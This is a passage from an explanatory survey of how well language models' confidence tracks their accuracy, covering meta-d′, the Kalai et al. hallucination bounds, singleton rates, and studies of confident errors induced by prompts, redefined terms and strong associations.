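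Michael and colleagues also attribute the hard–easy effect to noise, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. But the calculation above doesn't fit LifeEval well, because each question states the radius. A model with an accurate distribution of lifespans should report 10% for a three-year window, not 34%. The models' age guesses were almost as good as possible, but their estimates of how much lifespans vary may have been worse.

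Noise in the reports could also explain the observed averages. If a model reported the true probability 56% of the time and otherwise picked random numbers averaging 66%, its average confidence would be 34% on the hardest questions and 81% on the easiest, very close to the observed figures. However, a model with no randomness could produce the same averages by adjusting its confidence only 56% as far as it should. Claude Haiku 3 seems closer to the model with no randomness, since its average confidence hardly moved.

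The study does not separate these explanations. It uses one answer per model for each question, nearly always at a temperature that removes random sampling, so it doesn't measure how much a model's confidence varies when the question stays the same. Asking each question in many equivalent wordings would measure this. If most of the variation came from wording, averaging the reported confidences across wordings would make their relation to the radius more consistent, and a single correction for all questions could then remove much of the remaining error.

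### How wide a model thinks its error could be

LifeEval also tests confidence in numerical estimates. A guess of 78 for someone who dies at 84 is wrong at a radius of 5 and right at a radius of 10, so the test takes the size of an error into account. In the more common method, a person or model gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and the researcher counts how often it does. LifeEval sets the radius instead, so the model cannot improve its score by giving a very wide range.

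Confidence at different radii also shows what spread of errors a model's reports imply. If errors followed a normal distribution centred on the guess, a probability could be turned into a standard deviation. (A radius of 1 covers three whole years of age, or 1.5 years on each side.) Applied to the averages from Michael and colleagues, this gives:

| Radius | True probability | Implied standard deviation | Stated confidence | Implied standard deviation |
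|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6% | 12.4 years | 34.2% | 3.4 years |
| 20 years | 92.0% | 11.7 years | 80.5% | 15.8 years |

The true probabilities at both radii correspond to about the same spread, but no single normal distribution fits the stated ones. The stated probability at 1 year greatly overstates how precise the guesses are, and the one at 20 years overstates how common large errors are. A model like this would probably be overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones, so a test at only one width could show either, depending on the width.

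The calculation is only a rough guide because lifespans are not normally distributed and the averages combine people of all ages. It also combines eleven models that behaved quite differently.

### Adding plausible wrong answers

Listing plausible wrong answers, or distractors, with a question might lower a model's confidence by presenting it with competing answers. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared nine models on open questions and questions with a list of options, using three sets of factual questions.

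The lists mostly improved calibration. Chhikara reports that ECE fell by up to 90% and accuracy rose by up to 460% in relative terms. A 460% gain would take a model from, say, 5% to 28%, so large relative gains are easiest for models that start with very low accuracy. Smaller models benefited most but remained badly calibrated. Questions about people remained a problem.

ECE got worse only for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA. Chhikara describes this as a paradox of large models trained on human feedback, which start out fairly well calibrated but can become less so on easier questions.

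The lists always included the right answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the distractors. A model that is right on 30% of open questions with 80% confidence has a gap of 50 points. If the options raise its accuracy to 65% and its confidence stays at 80%, the gap shrinks to 15 points, even though the model is no better at judging its answers. The same rise in accuracy would widen the gap for a model that was already underconfident, which could explain the two exceptions.

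A cleaner test would keep the right answer and the number of options fixed and change only how plausible the wrong options are. If a model is well calibrated, replacing Japan with Chile on a list that contains Argentina should lower its confidence by about as much as its accuracy.

The number of options may also affect calibration. *Self-Ensemble* reports that, on multiple-choice questions with many options, models are underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. A calibrated model could also fit that description. If it gives 60% confidence to each of ten answers and six are right, its confidence is below 100% on the six and above zero on the other four. The pattern is a fault only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than its information allows. The paper's method splits the options into smaller groups and combines the model's predictions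 across them. It outperformed ordinary answering on three models and three datasets.

Distractors can also test an answer the model has already given. *CaliDist* adds distracting text to the prompt, measures how much the model's prediction and uncertainty change, and scales the original confidence accordingly. Across six models and seven classification tests, this reduced average ECE from 23% to 7%. The result fits the finding that answers with small margins change more easily under quantization and typing errors. But the 7% is an average over all questions, so it could still hide errors on close and easy questions that cancel out.

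### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

Servajean and Servajean note that AUROC depends partly on how much information a model has for the task, so AUROC cannot show on its own whether the model gets worse at recognising its errors on harder questions.

The example of the two lamps shows how strong this dependence is. Suppose an observer ranks its choices by |d|, the distance of its noisy impression from the boundary, and all the pairs of lamps have the same evidence strength. No other ranking could do better with the same information, but the AUROC still varies:

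| Evidence strength | Share right | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 84% | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 98% | 4 | 0.96 |

The quantity d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well the observer can tell the two situations apart. The impressions centre on +Δ when the left lamp is brighter and on −Δ when the right lamp is brighter, and d′ is the distance between these centres divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the lamp example the standard deviation is 1, so d′ is twice the evidence strength.

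Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the observed confidence does. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

An observer that is right 98% of the time has a d′ of 4. If its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.80, it separates right from wrong no better than an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, so its efficiency is 0.5. An observer that is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66 has an efficiency of 1, although its AUROC is lower. (Researchers normally estimate meta-d′ from the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, not from the AUROC.)

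In the city-population tests by Kumaran and colleagues, the margin of Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.59, but an ideal observer with the same accuracy would reach only about 0.60 if every pair were equally hard. The low figure may therefore reflect how little information the model had about the populations, rather than how poorly the margin reflected that information. However, the real pairs varied in difficulty, which usually lets an ideal observer score higher, and Qwen's bias towards option A also complicates the comparison. The margin's efficiency could therefore be well below 1.

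The confidence scale can change the AUROC even when the underlying confidence stays the same. The observer that is right 84% of the time has an AUROC of 0.80 on a continuous scale. If it can only report "sure" or "unsure", and says "sure" when it has at least an 88% chance of being right, the AUROC falls to 0.73. If it says "sure" at anything above 55%, the AUROC is 0.56, because most of its wrong answers are now in the same category as its right ones. Efficiency calculated directly from these figures would make the observer look much worse at judging its own answers, although only its reporting has changed.

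Fitting meta-d′ to the counts helps because the fit also estimates the thresholds between the observer's confidence levels. In principle, it gives the same efficiency for both two-level scales, but a badly placed threshold leaves too little data. For example, an observer that said "sure" only when its confidence was above 99.75% would say it for about 23 right answers out of 1,000 choices and probably no wrong ones, and many values of meta-d′ would fit those counts.

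Language models tend to use only a few round numbers when they state their confidence. On LifeEval, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B gave a multiple of 5% in every answer. Rounding to 5% would do little harm if the answers were spread over the whole scale, but a model that nearly always gives 90% or 95% is in effect using a two-level scale. Token probabilities are much less affected, with fewer than 1% at multiples of 5% for the three models where Michael and colleagues could read them.

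Metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, is least reliable close to the decision boundary. When the two lamps are equally bright, d′ is zero and the ratio is undefined. At a d′ of 0.1, where the observer is right 52% of the time, an error of 0.1 in the estimate of meta-d′ changes the efficiency by 1, enough to make an ideal observer appear to have no insight. Studying the boundary with this measure therefore requires either a very large number of near-ties or somewhat easier questions.

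## Why a calibrated model still makes errors, some of them confident

If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong. Even among 20 such answers, the chance of at least one error is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A single confident error is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. The number of confident errors is better evidence, because we can compare it with the number expected from a calibrated model, which is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the same answers.

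On a small test, a calibrated model can by chance make many more errors than expected. If it gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, it should get about 5 wrong, but it has a 3% chance of getting 10 or more wrong. With 10,000 answers, twice the expected number of errors would be practically impossible.

### Which errors are confident

In the earlier example of the two lamps, suppose the brightness difference Δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The observer is wrong 15.9% of the time. When its impression d is 1.5 from the boundary, its choice has a 95% chance of being correct (1 / (1 + exp(−3))). It makes an error at least that far from the boundary only when the noise is at least 2.5 in the wrong direction, which happens in 0.62% of choices. So about 4% of its errors (0.62 / 15.9) come with at least 95% confidence, even though its confidence is perfectly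 calibrated.

The share depends on how hard the questions are. The table assumes that the observer knows the evidence strength.

| Evidence strength | Share wrong | Errors with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.1% of errors |
| 1 | 16% | 4% of errors |
| 2 | 2.3% | 14% of errors |

Errors are common on close questions but almost never confident. They are rare on easy questions, but a larger share of them are confident because the observer knows the question is easy.

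Confident errors can even be the majority. Suppose a calibrated model gives 9,000 answers at 95% confidence and 1,000 at 60%. It should make 450 errors in the first group and 400 in the second, so 53% of its errors are confident. This happens because most of the questions were easy for the model, but someone who looks only at its mistakes could easily conclude that it is badly overconfident.

### From writing statements to judging them

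This arithmetic takes the error rate as given. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, try to explain why a model makes errors at all, even if its training text contains none. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It connects writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them:

1. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Write |V| and |E| for the number in each set. The training text contains only valid statements.
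2. The model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.
3. Make a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E.
4. Turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Call the share of the test it gets wrong err_iiv, for "is it valid".

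The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If the model's output resembles the training text, about 30% of it will also be statements below the threshold. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for only a little of that 30% and the rest must be errors.

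### What δ measures

The quantity δ allows for the "about" in that last step:

δ = |share of the model's output above the threshold − share of the training text above the threshold|

When statements above the threshold make up 60% of the model's output and 70% of the training text, δ is 0.1. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by 1.56, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to one, would raise the 60% to 70%.

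Pretraining tends to make this kind of correction by itself. It minimises cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of this loss as the multiplying factor moves away from 1. If δ is above zero, adjusting the factor can reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum should have a δ close to zero, provided it is flexible enough to approximate the adjustment.

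As evidence that δ is small, the paper reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. This support is indirect because the chart compares confidence with accuracy rather than measuring δ.

A small δ is also easy to achieve. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without distinguishing true statements from false ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that this kind of calibration becomes stricter as the statements are divided into more groups, and δ uses only two.

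### Birthdays, and choices between two answers

The same bound holds for answers to questions, with V and E counted for each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong and δ is 0.01, then

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01 = 0.18

so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

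For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the bound is close to the true error rate. If the model always gives a date and spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. Since no date is above the threshold, the total probability of such dates is zero in both the model's output and the training text, so δ is zero. The bound is 99.5%, and the model is wrong 99.7% of the time.

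However, the bound is useless for a choice between two cities. There is only one wrong answer, so the threshold is 100%. No probability can exceed that, so the classifier rejects everything and err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1 − δ, which is never above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with C options and no way to abstain. A model's error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest classifier error that any model of the same type could reach. With two options, the factor is 1. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence starting with "He". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each, whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct, and its error rate is at least 50%.

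The model could reach this error rate by giving each ending 50%, which puts it exactly on the decision boundary. It could also give "her mind" 99% every time, and then half its answers would be confident errors. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the theorem does not distinguish between them.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Kalai and Vempala introduced this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can abstain.

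The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If we remove a random example from the training text and its fact appeared only there, the remaining text doesn't contain that fact. The singleton rate therefore estimates how often the next example will be about a fact the model has never seen. The errors come from those unseen facts, even if the model remembers every fact it saw once.

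With at least 99% probability, for N training examples,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is an approximation for a very large number of training examples. With δ set to zero, the formula's lower bound on the error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. For 10,000 examples, the formula doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate above zero.

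The theorem also assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, but there could be fewer if, for instance, people mostly ask about celebrities.

A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), keeps the bound and discusses where it is informative. Almost all country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the lower bound on the error rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because websites, CVs and other publications repeat them, yet models often invent references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a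 poor way to store titles, compared with a database.

More training data would not necessarily remove the floor. Under some assumptions, the 2023 bound becomes uninformative as the training text grows. However, *Innovation* (2026) proves that a model that gives some probability to statements beyond its training data must also produce errors at a comparable rate, no matter how much data it was trained on.

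### Sounding certain without high confidence

The bounds apply to how often a model is wrong, not to how probable each wrong answer is. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives an example of a learning method whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer in the training text. For people whose birthdays it has not seen, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over all the dates.

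This learner has a δ of zero and makes many errors. None of them are confident errors when confidence is measured by answer probability, because the learner gives each wrong date a probability of at most 1/365, or 0.27%.

A reader would probably still find a calibrated model overconfident when it guesses a birthday, because "She was born on 7 March" sounds certain. Most people who write down a birthday know it, so they don't hedge, and a model trained on their text will tend to use the same wording even when it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that it would sound unnatural to state such low confidence precisely, for example by claiming to be "1/365 certain" of a date.

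Averaging probability over a whole sentence can also be misleading. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, of which eight have a probability of 95% each and two make up the date, with a combined probability of 1/365. The geometric mean over all ten tokens is 53%, almost 200 times the probability of the date. To measure the model's confidence in the birthday, a researcher has to look at the probability of the date alone.

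In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes the same problem with a chatbot that confidently gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation.

A distribution spread thinly over many dates would usually produce three different dates in three samples. If the model had given one date a probability of 95%, three independent samples would all differ less than 1% of the time. But three different dates don't show that the probability was spread evenly, because even with 50% on one date, the samples could all differ up to half the time.

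Asking the model the same question again would therefore expose many errors that sound certain, but it would rarely expose a wrong date to which the model assigns 95% probability. In a calibrated model, at most one in twenty answers with a probability of 95% or more is wrong, and the singleton theorem does not explain why those particular answers are wrong.

### Two meanings of calibration

The *Nature* paper concludes that models trained to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated. This is true when calibration is measured by δ, but the models' confidence may still be a good guide to their accuracy.

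Suppose the training text always gives people's birthdays, and a model knows 80% of the birthdays that users ask about. It answers those questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. It gives each of these responses a probability of 100%, so all of its output is above the threshold. Only 80% of the training text is above the threshold, because the model gives the other birthdays zero probability. The difference, δ, is 0.2, which is large enough to cancel the floor on errors. The model's expected calibration error on the birthdays it gives is still zero, because it is fully confident in them and they are all correct.

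For the same reason, the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and its only failure is that it imitates the training text poorly. They argue that language models keep guessing after further training partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

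### Tests on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the singleton rate, miscalibration and errors are related. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 more. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it did not match a real one.

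As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and do not check it strictly. Their measure of miscalibration is also stricter than δ, because it compares the model's probabilities with the true ones across many bins.

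The bigram results may have another cause. A model that chooses each item based only on the previous one can easily combine the first half of one film's record with the second half of another's, even if it has seen both. A high singleton rate means the training data contain more distinct films, which probably makes such mix-ups more common.

The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving some training examples extra weight. In some cases, doing this for 312 of 5,000 film records halved a bigram model's hallucination rate without changing the singleton rate. This fits the theorem, which allows fewer errors when miscalibration is greater.

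The results were less consistent for four older neural language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, which the researchers trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, but the same repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10% in GPT-2 but did not help T5. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any model.

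GPT-2 is more similar to today's language models, so its results weaken the case for deliberate miscalibration. Miscalibration removes the theorem's guarantee of many errors, but the theorem does not predict that there will be fewer.

T5-small hallucinated less after the intervention, but its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed about the same, while the accuracy of an untreated model kept improving. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may learn to produce the repeated facts too often. A model that wrote mostly about a few people it described accurately would make fewer errors when the prompt left the subject open, but it might do no better when a user chose the subject.

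### Confident errors from limited memory

In the singleton theorem, models make errors about facts that are absent from their training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) removes that cause by assuming that the training data contains every true fact. The model then has to determine whether a statement is one of those facts, but it has too little memory to store them all exactly.

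Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, a model with limited memory minimises its loss by giving every fact the same high confidence, giving most false statements zero confidence, and giving the remaining false statements the same confidence as the facts. This uses the memory better than forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. The remaining false statements are errors to which the model assigns high confidence, unlike its guesses about birthdays, which each get little.

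A model needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, where ε is the share of false statements it accepts. Keeping that share to 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and keeping it to 0.1% takes 10. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3 bits per fact, so removing the last few errors takes a lot of memory.

A model that confidently accepts some false statements can still be calibrated, depending on what people ask it. If half the statements it judges are true, and it accepts all of those and 1% of the false ones, about 99% of the statements it accepts are true, and a confidence of 99% minimises its loss. If the same model then has to judge 100 false statements for every true one, it will accept about one false statement for each true one, and its 99% confidence will be right only half the time.

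Guo and Li found the predicted tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models trained further on invented ID numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs). These cases are close to ideal for the theory because nobody can infer one such number from another. A model can often use other things it knows to rule out a false statement about cities or writers, so the theory may describe errors about those subjects less well.

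## Confident errors far from the boundary

Language models give some wrong answers with wide margins, and often repeat them when asked again. If random noise caused every error, most errors would lie near the decision boundary and have low confidence, as they do for the observer with the two lamps. A bias can produce the same error ten times in a row, but noise that changes each time rarely would.

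### A boundary in the wrong place

Suppose a dark filter covers the left lamp and the observer doesn't know about it. The observer's impression is now

d = Δ + b + noise

where b is the bias, which stays the same on every look. Let the left lamp be brighter by 1 and the filter take away 3, so Δ = 1 and b = −3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, as before. Then d averages −2, and the observer picks the wrong lamp 98% of the time. On those wrong choices,

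mean |d| = 2 + φ(2) / Φ(2) = 2 + 0.054 / 0.977 = 2.06

| Observer, Δ = 1 | Share wrong | Mean \|d\|, wrong choices | Mean \|d\|, correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 16% | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Bias of −3 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

With the filter in place, the rare correct choices are the hesitant ones.

The observer still switches its choice of lamp at d = 0, but this now corresponds to a true difference of 3. Its confidence measures the distance from this misplaced boundary. If it knows that the lamps always differ by 1 but doesn't know about the filter, it will be 98% confident at |d| = 2.06. If each lamp is brighter half the time, that choice is correct only 13% of the time.

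Anyone who discovers the filter can correct for it by adding 3 to every d. Qwen 2.5 7B's preference for the lower of two circles was a bias of this kind. A bias that differs from question to question is harder to correct. Suppose b is fixed for each pair of lamps but varies between pairs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Over many pairs, the bias acts like extra noise, and the observer is right 62% of the time. At |d| = 2.06, it is right 60% of the time, not 98%. A temperature of 10 would calibrate its confidence on average but would not identify which pairs have a large bias.

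Looking at the same pair again does not reveal the bias either, because only the noise changes. With a bias of −3, there is a 79% chance that ten more looks would all lead to the wrong lamp.

A misleading cue can have a similar effect in a language model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three exam answers about happiness and asked which was written by a 17-year-old male, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written formally, and DeepSeek V4 attributed his answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials, compared with 28 expected from guessing. Across all three texts, it was right 23% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 trials. The experiment used only three texts, so it illustrates a directional error but cannot show how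 common such errors are.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confident in a wrong answer because it learned a wrong fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to exclude this by using only questions that a model had already answered correctly. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without the training that turns it into an assistant, and a larger Gemma model. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The method has four steps:

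1. Ask each question six times with a plain prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the answer key.
2. Ask again with extra text in front. One version asks for help with a school project in a childlike tone. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
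3. Keep the questions the model now gets wrong. Measure its certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap between the probabilities of the top two first tokens, and by semantic entropy.
4. Take equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and set the threshold that minimises the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

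That share is weak evidence of anything beyond noise, because any threshold between two overlapping groups leaves some errors on the wrong side. For the lamp observer without a filter, the rule puts the threshold at |d| = 0.83 at an evidence strength of 1, and 21% of the errors exceed it. The figure is 31% at a strength of 0.5 and 7% at a strength of 2. An unbiased and perfectly calibrated observer could therefore produce most of the reported range.

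The threshold for counting an answer as "certain" can also be low. For Mistral 7B with the childlike prompt, it was a probability of 50%, and a calibrated model would be wrong on almost half the answers it gave with 51% probability. The assistant version of Mistral is a clearer case of confident error, since it assigned a probability of at least 90% to about 20% of its wrong answers.

The overlap between the two prompts is better evidence. If fresh noise caused the confident errors each time, the school-project prompt and the Alice–Bob prompt should produce them on different questions. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions with a confident error under both prompts by the number with one under either. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size from each prompt's errors. They also calculated the overlap for equally large sets of the least certain errors. These are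 the results for TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability:

| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 18% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B, assistant | 8% | 19% | 36% |

The two prompts produced confident errors on the same questions far more often than chance would predict, so these errors depend on something about the question and the model that both prompts share. But hesitant errors also recurred on the same questions, almost as often as confident ones in the three models without assistant training. Part of the overlap therefore occurs only because a question tends to produce a similar level of certainty each time.

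Some of the confident errors may be correct answers. One of the paper's six examples asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The answer in the key is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model answered Molly Parker, who played the same character in the remake. Another example asks for the term for the number of species in an area. The model answered "species richness", the usual term in ecology, but the answer in the key is "biodiversity". The model gave its answer a probability of only 31%. The researchers did filter out synonyms and small variations in wording, which removed 10% to 45% of the candidate errors.

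### Whether the prompts create the errors

Few users introduce a question with a story about Alice and Bob. A later paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), therefore added prompts with instructions to answer truthfully and 56 realistic prompts, such as ordinary requests for help. Human raters judged the realistic prompts neutral. The paper sorts errors by whether the model's parameters encode the correct answer and whether the model gives the wrong one with high certainty, and concentrates on errors that meet both conditions.

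With every kind of prompt, the models missed about 4% to 14% of the questions they had earlier answered correctly six times. The strange story in the Alice–Bob prompt made little difference. On Natural Questions, Llama missed 13.9% of the questions it knew with that prompt, 11.9% when told to be truthful and 10.6% with realistic prompts. However, the knowledge test included three example questions and the later prompts only one, so some of the errors may come from this change of format rather than from the added sentences.

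The knowledge test, which requires six correct answers, is also easier to pass than it seems. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit margin, so a correct answer with a probability of 73%, against 27% for the only alternative, is sampled 88% of the time. Five samples would then all be correct about half the time. Some answers that count as known may therefore have had only a modest lead before the temperature was lowered.

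To check the classification, the researchers averaged the models' internal activations separately over right answers and errors, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations while the models answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models knew and 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The knowledge test therefore separates two kinds of error, although the intervention left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

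With realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were made with certainty above the threshold. The table shows the average share for four of the models.

| Model | First-token probability, TriviaQA | First-token probability, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 40% | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 27% | 30% | 15% | 20% |
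| Mistral 7B, assistant | 22% | 29% | 23% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B, assistant | 25% | 29% | 21% | 24% |

These figures are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Mistral 7B missed about 5% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 9% in Natural Questions, so its confident errors, as measured by first-token probability, were roughly 1% and 4% of the questions it knew.

Some errors remained at high certainty at every threshold the researchers tried, so the choice of threshold does not create the effect. They also used the stricter of two ways to set the threshold. The other way, which kept the natural mix of many right answers and few errors, gave a lower threshold and counted more errors as confident. Confident errors recurred on the same questions across different realistic prompts. On Natural Questions, the overlap for Mistral 7B was 41%, compared with 14% for random errors.

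Simhi and colleagues induced the errors, which they describe as a main limitation because errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. The results show that a model can be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly in another context, but the rates apply only to these prompts and to models from 2024.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar definitions

A contract may define "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and a clause many pages later may require a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the clause will probably assume the usual, broader meaning. In the observer's terms, the usual meaning corresponds to a large b, and nothing in the clause is evidence against it.

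*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models with four-option questions based on an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about common words with a new meaning, 25% about invented words and 15% about words used in their usual sense. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model released in September 2026, was wrong on 37%, 13% and 4%. Both models did better with invented words than with common words given a new meaning, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the errors.

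The researchers then sampled ten more answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash for each of 761 questions. Its greedy answer had been wrong on 229 of them, and on 93 of those (41%) all ten samples repeated the wrong answer. A majority vote was still wrong on 142 of the 229. Voting failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined words, compared with 43% of the errors on words with their usual meaning.

On redefined words, disagreement among the ten samples separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, and stated confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. On the other words, the signals ranged from 0.60 to 0.72, so they were weak on all words and nearly useless on redefined ones, where the model lacked the new definition and had no reason to expect it.

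Supplying the source's definition raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to explain the term first, without the source, raised accuracy only to 71%, because this corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. The model's own explanation presumably contained the usual meaning that had misled it.

The results on real contracts are less clear. Definitions raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra from 79% to 84%, and about half the original errors remained. Some of those errors may be due to faulty questions, since language models drafted the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 contract questions against their sources, both supported the key on only 13. Both supported the key on 18 of 20 questions about the invented vocabulary, so that part of the study is more reliable.

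High confidence may be reasonable in these cases. If a word has its usual meaning in 95% of documents, a model given no definition should be 95% confident in that meaning. The researchers selected words with special definitions, so the error rates they measured do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary documents.

### Associations that override known facts

A model may have all the facts it needs and still answer wrongly because it follows a stronger association. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a scientist who contributed to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The condition rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because he is so closely associated with special relativity.

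They built 2,925 such questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each model saw a description that fitted both, a decisive fact that ruled one out, and the two names. Two separate questions tested it on the decisive facts about each scientist. The models could not search the web.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Wrong when both facts known | Errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
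| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

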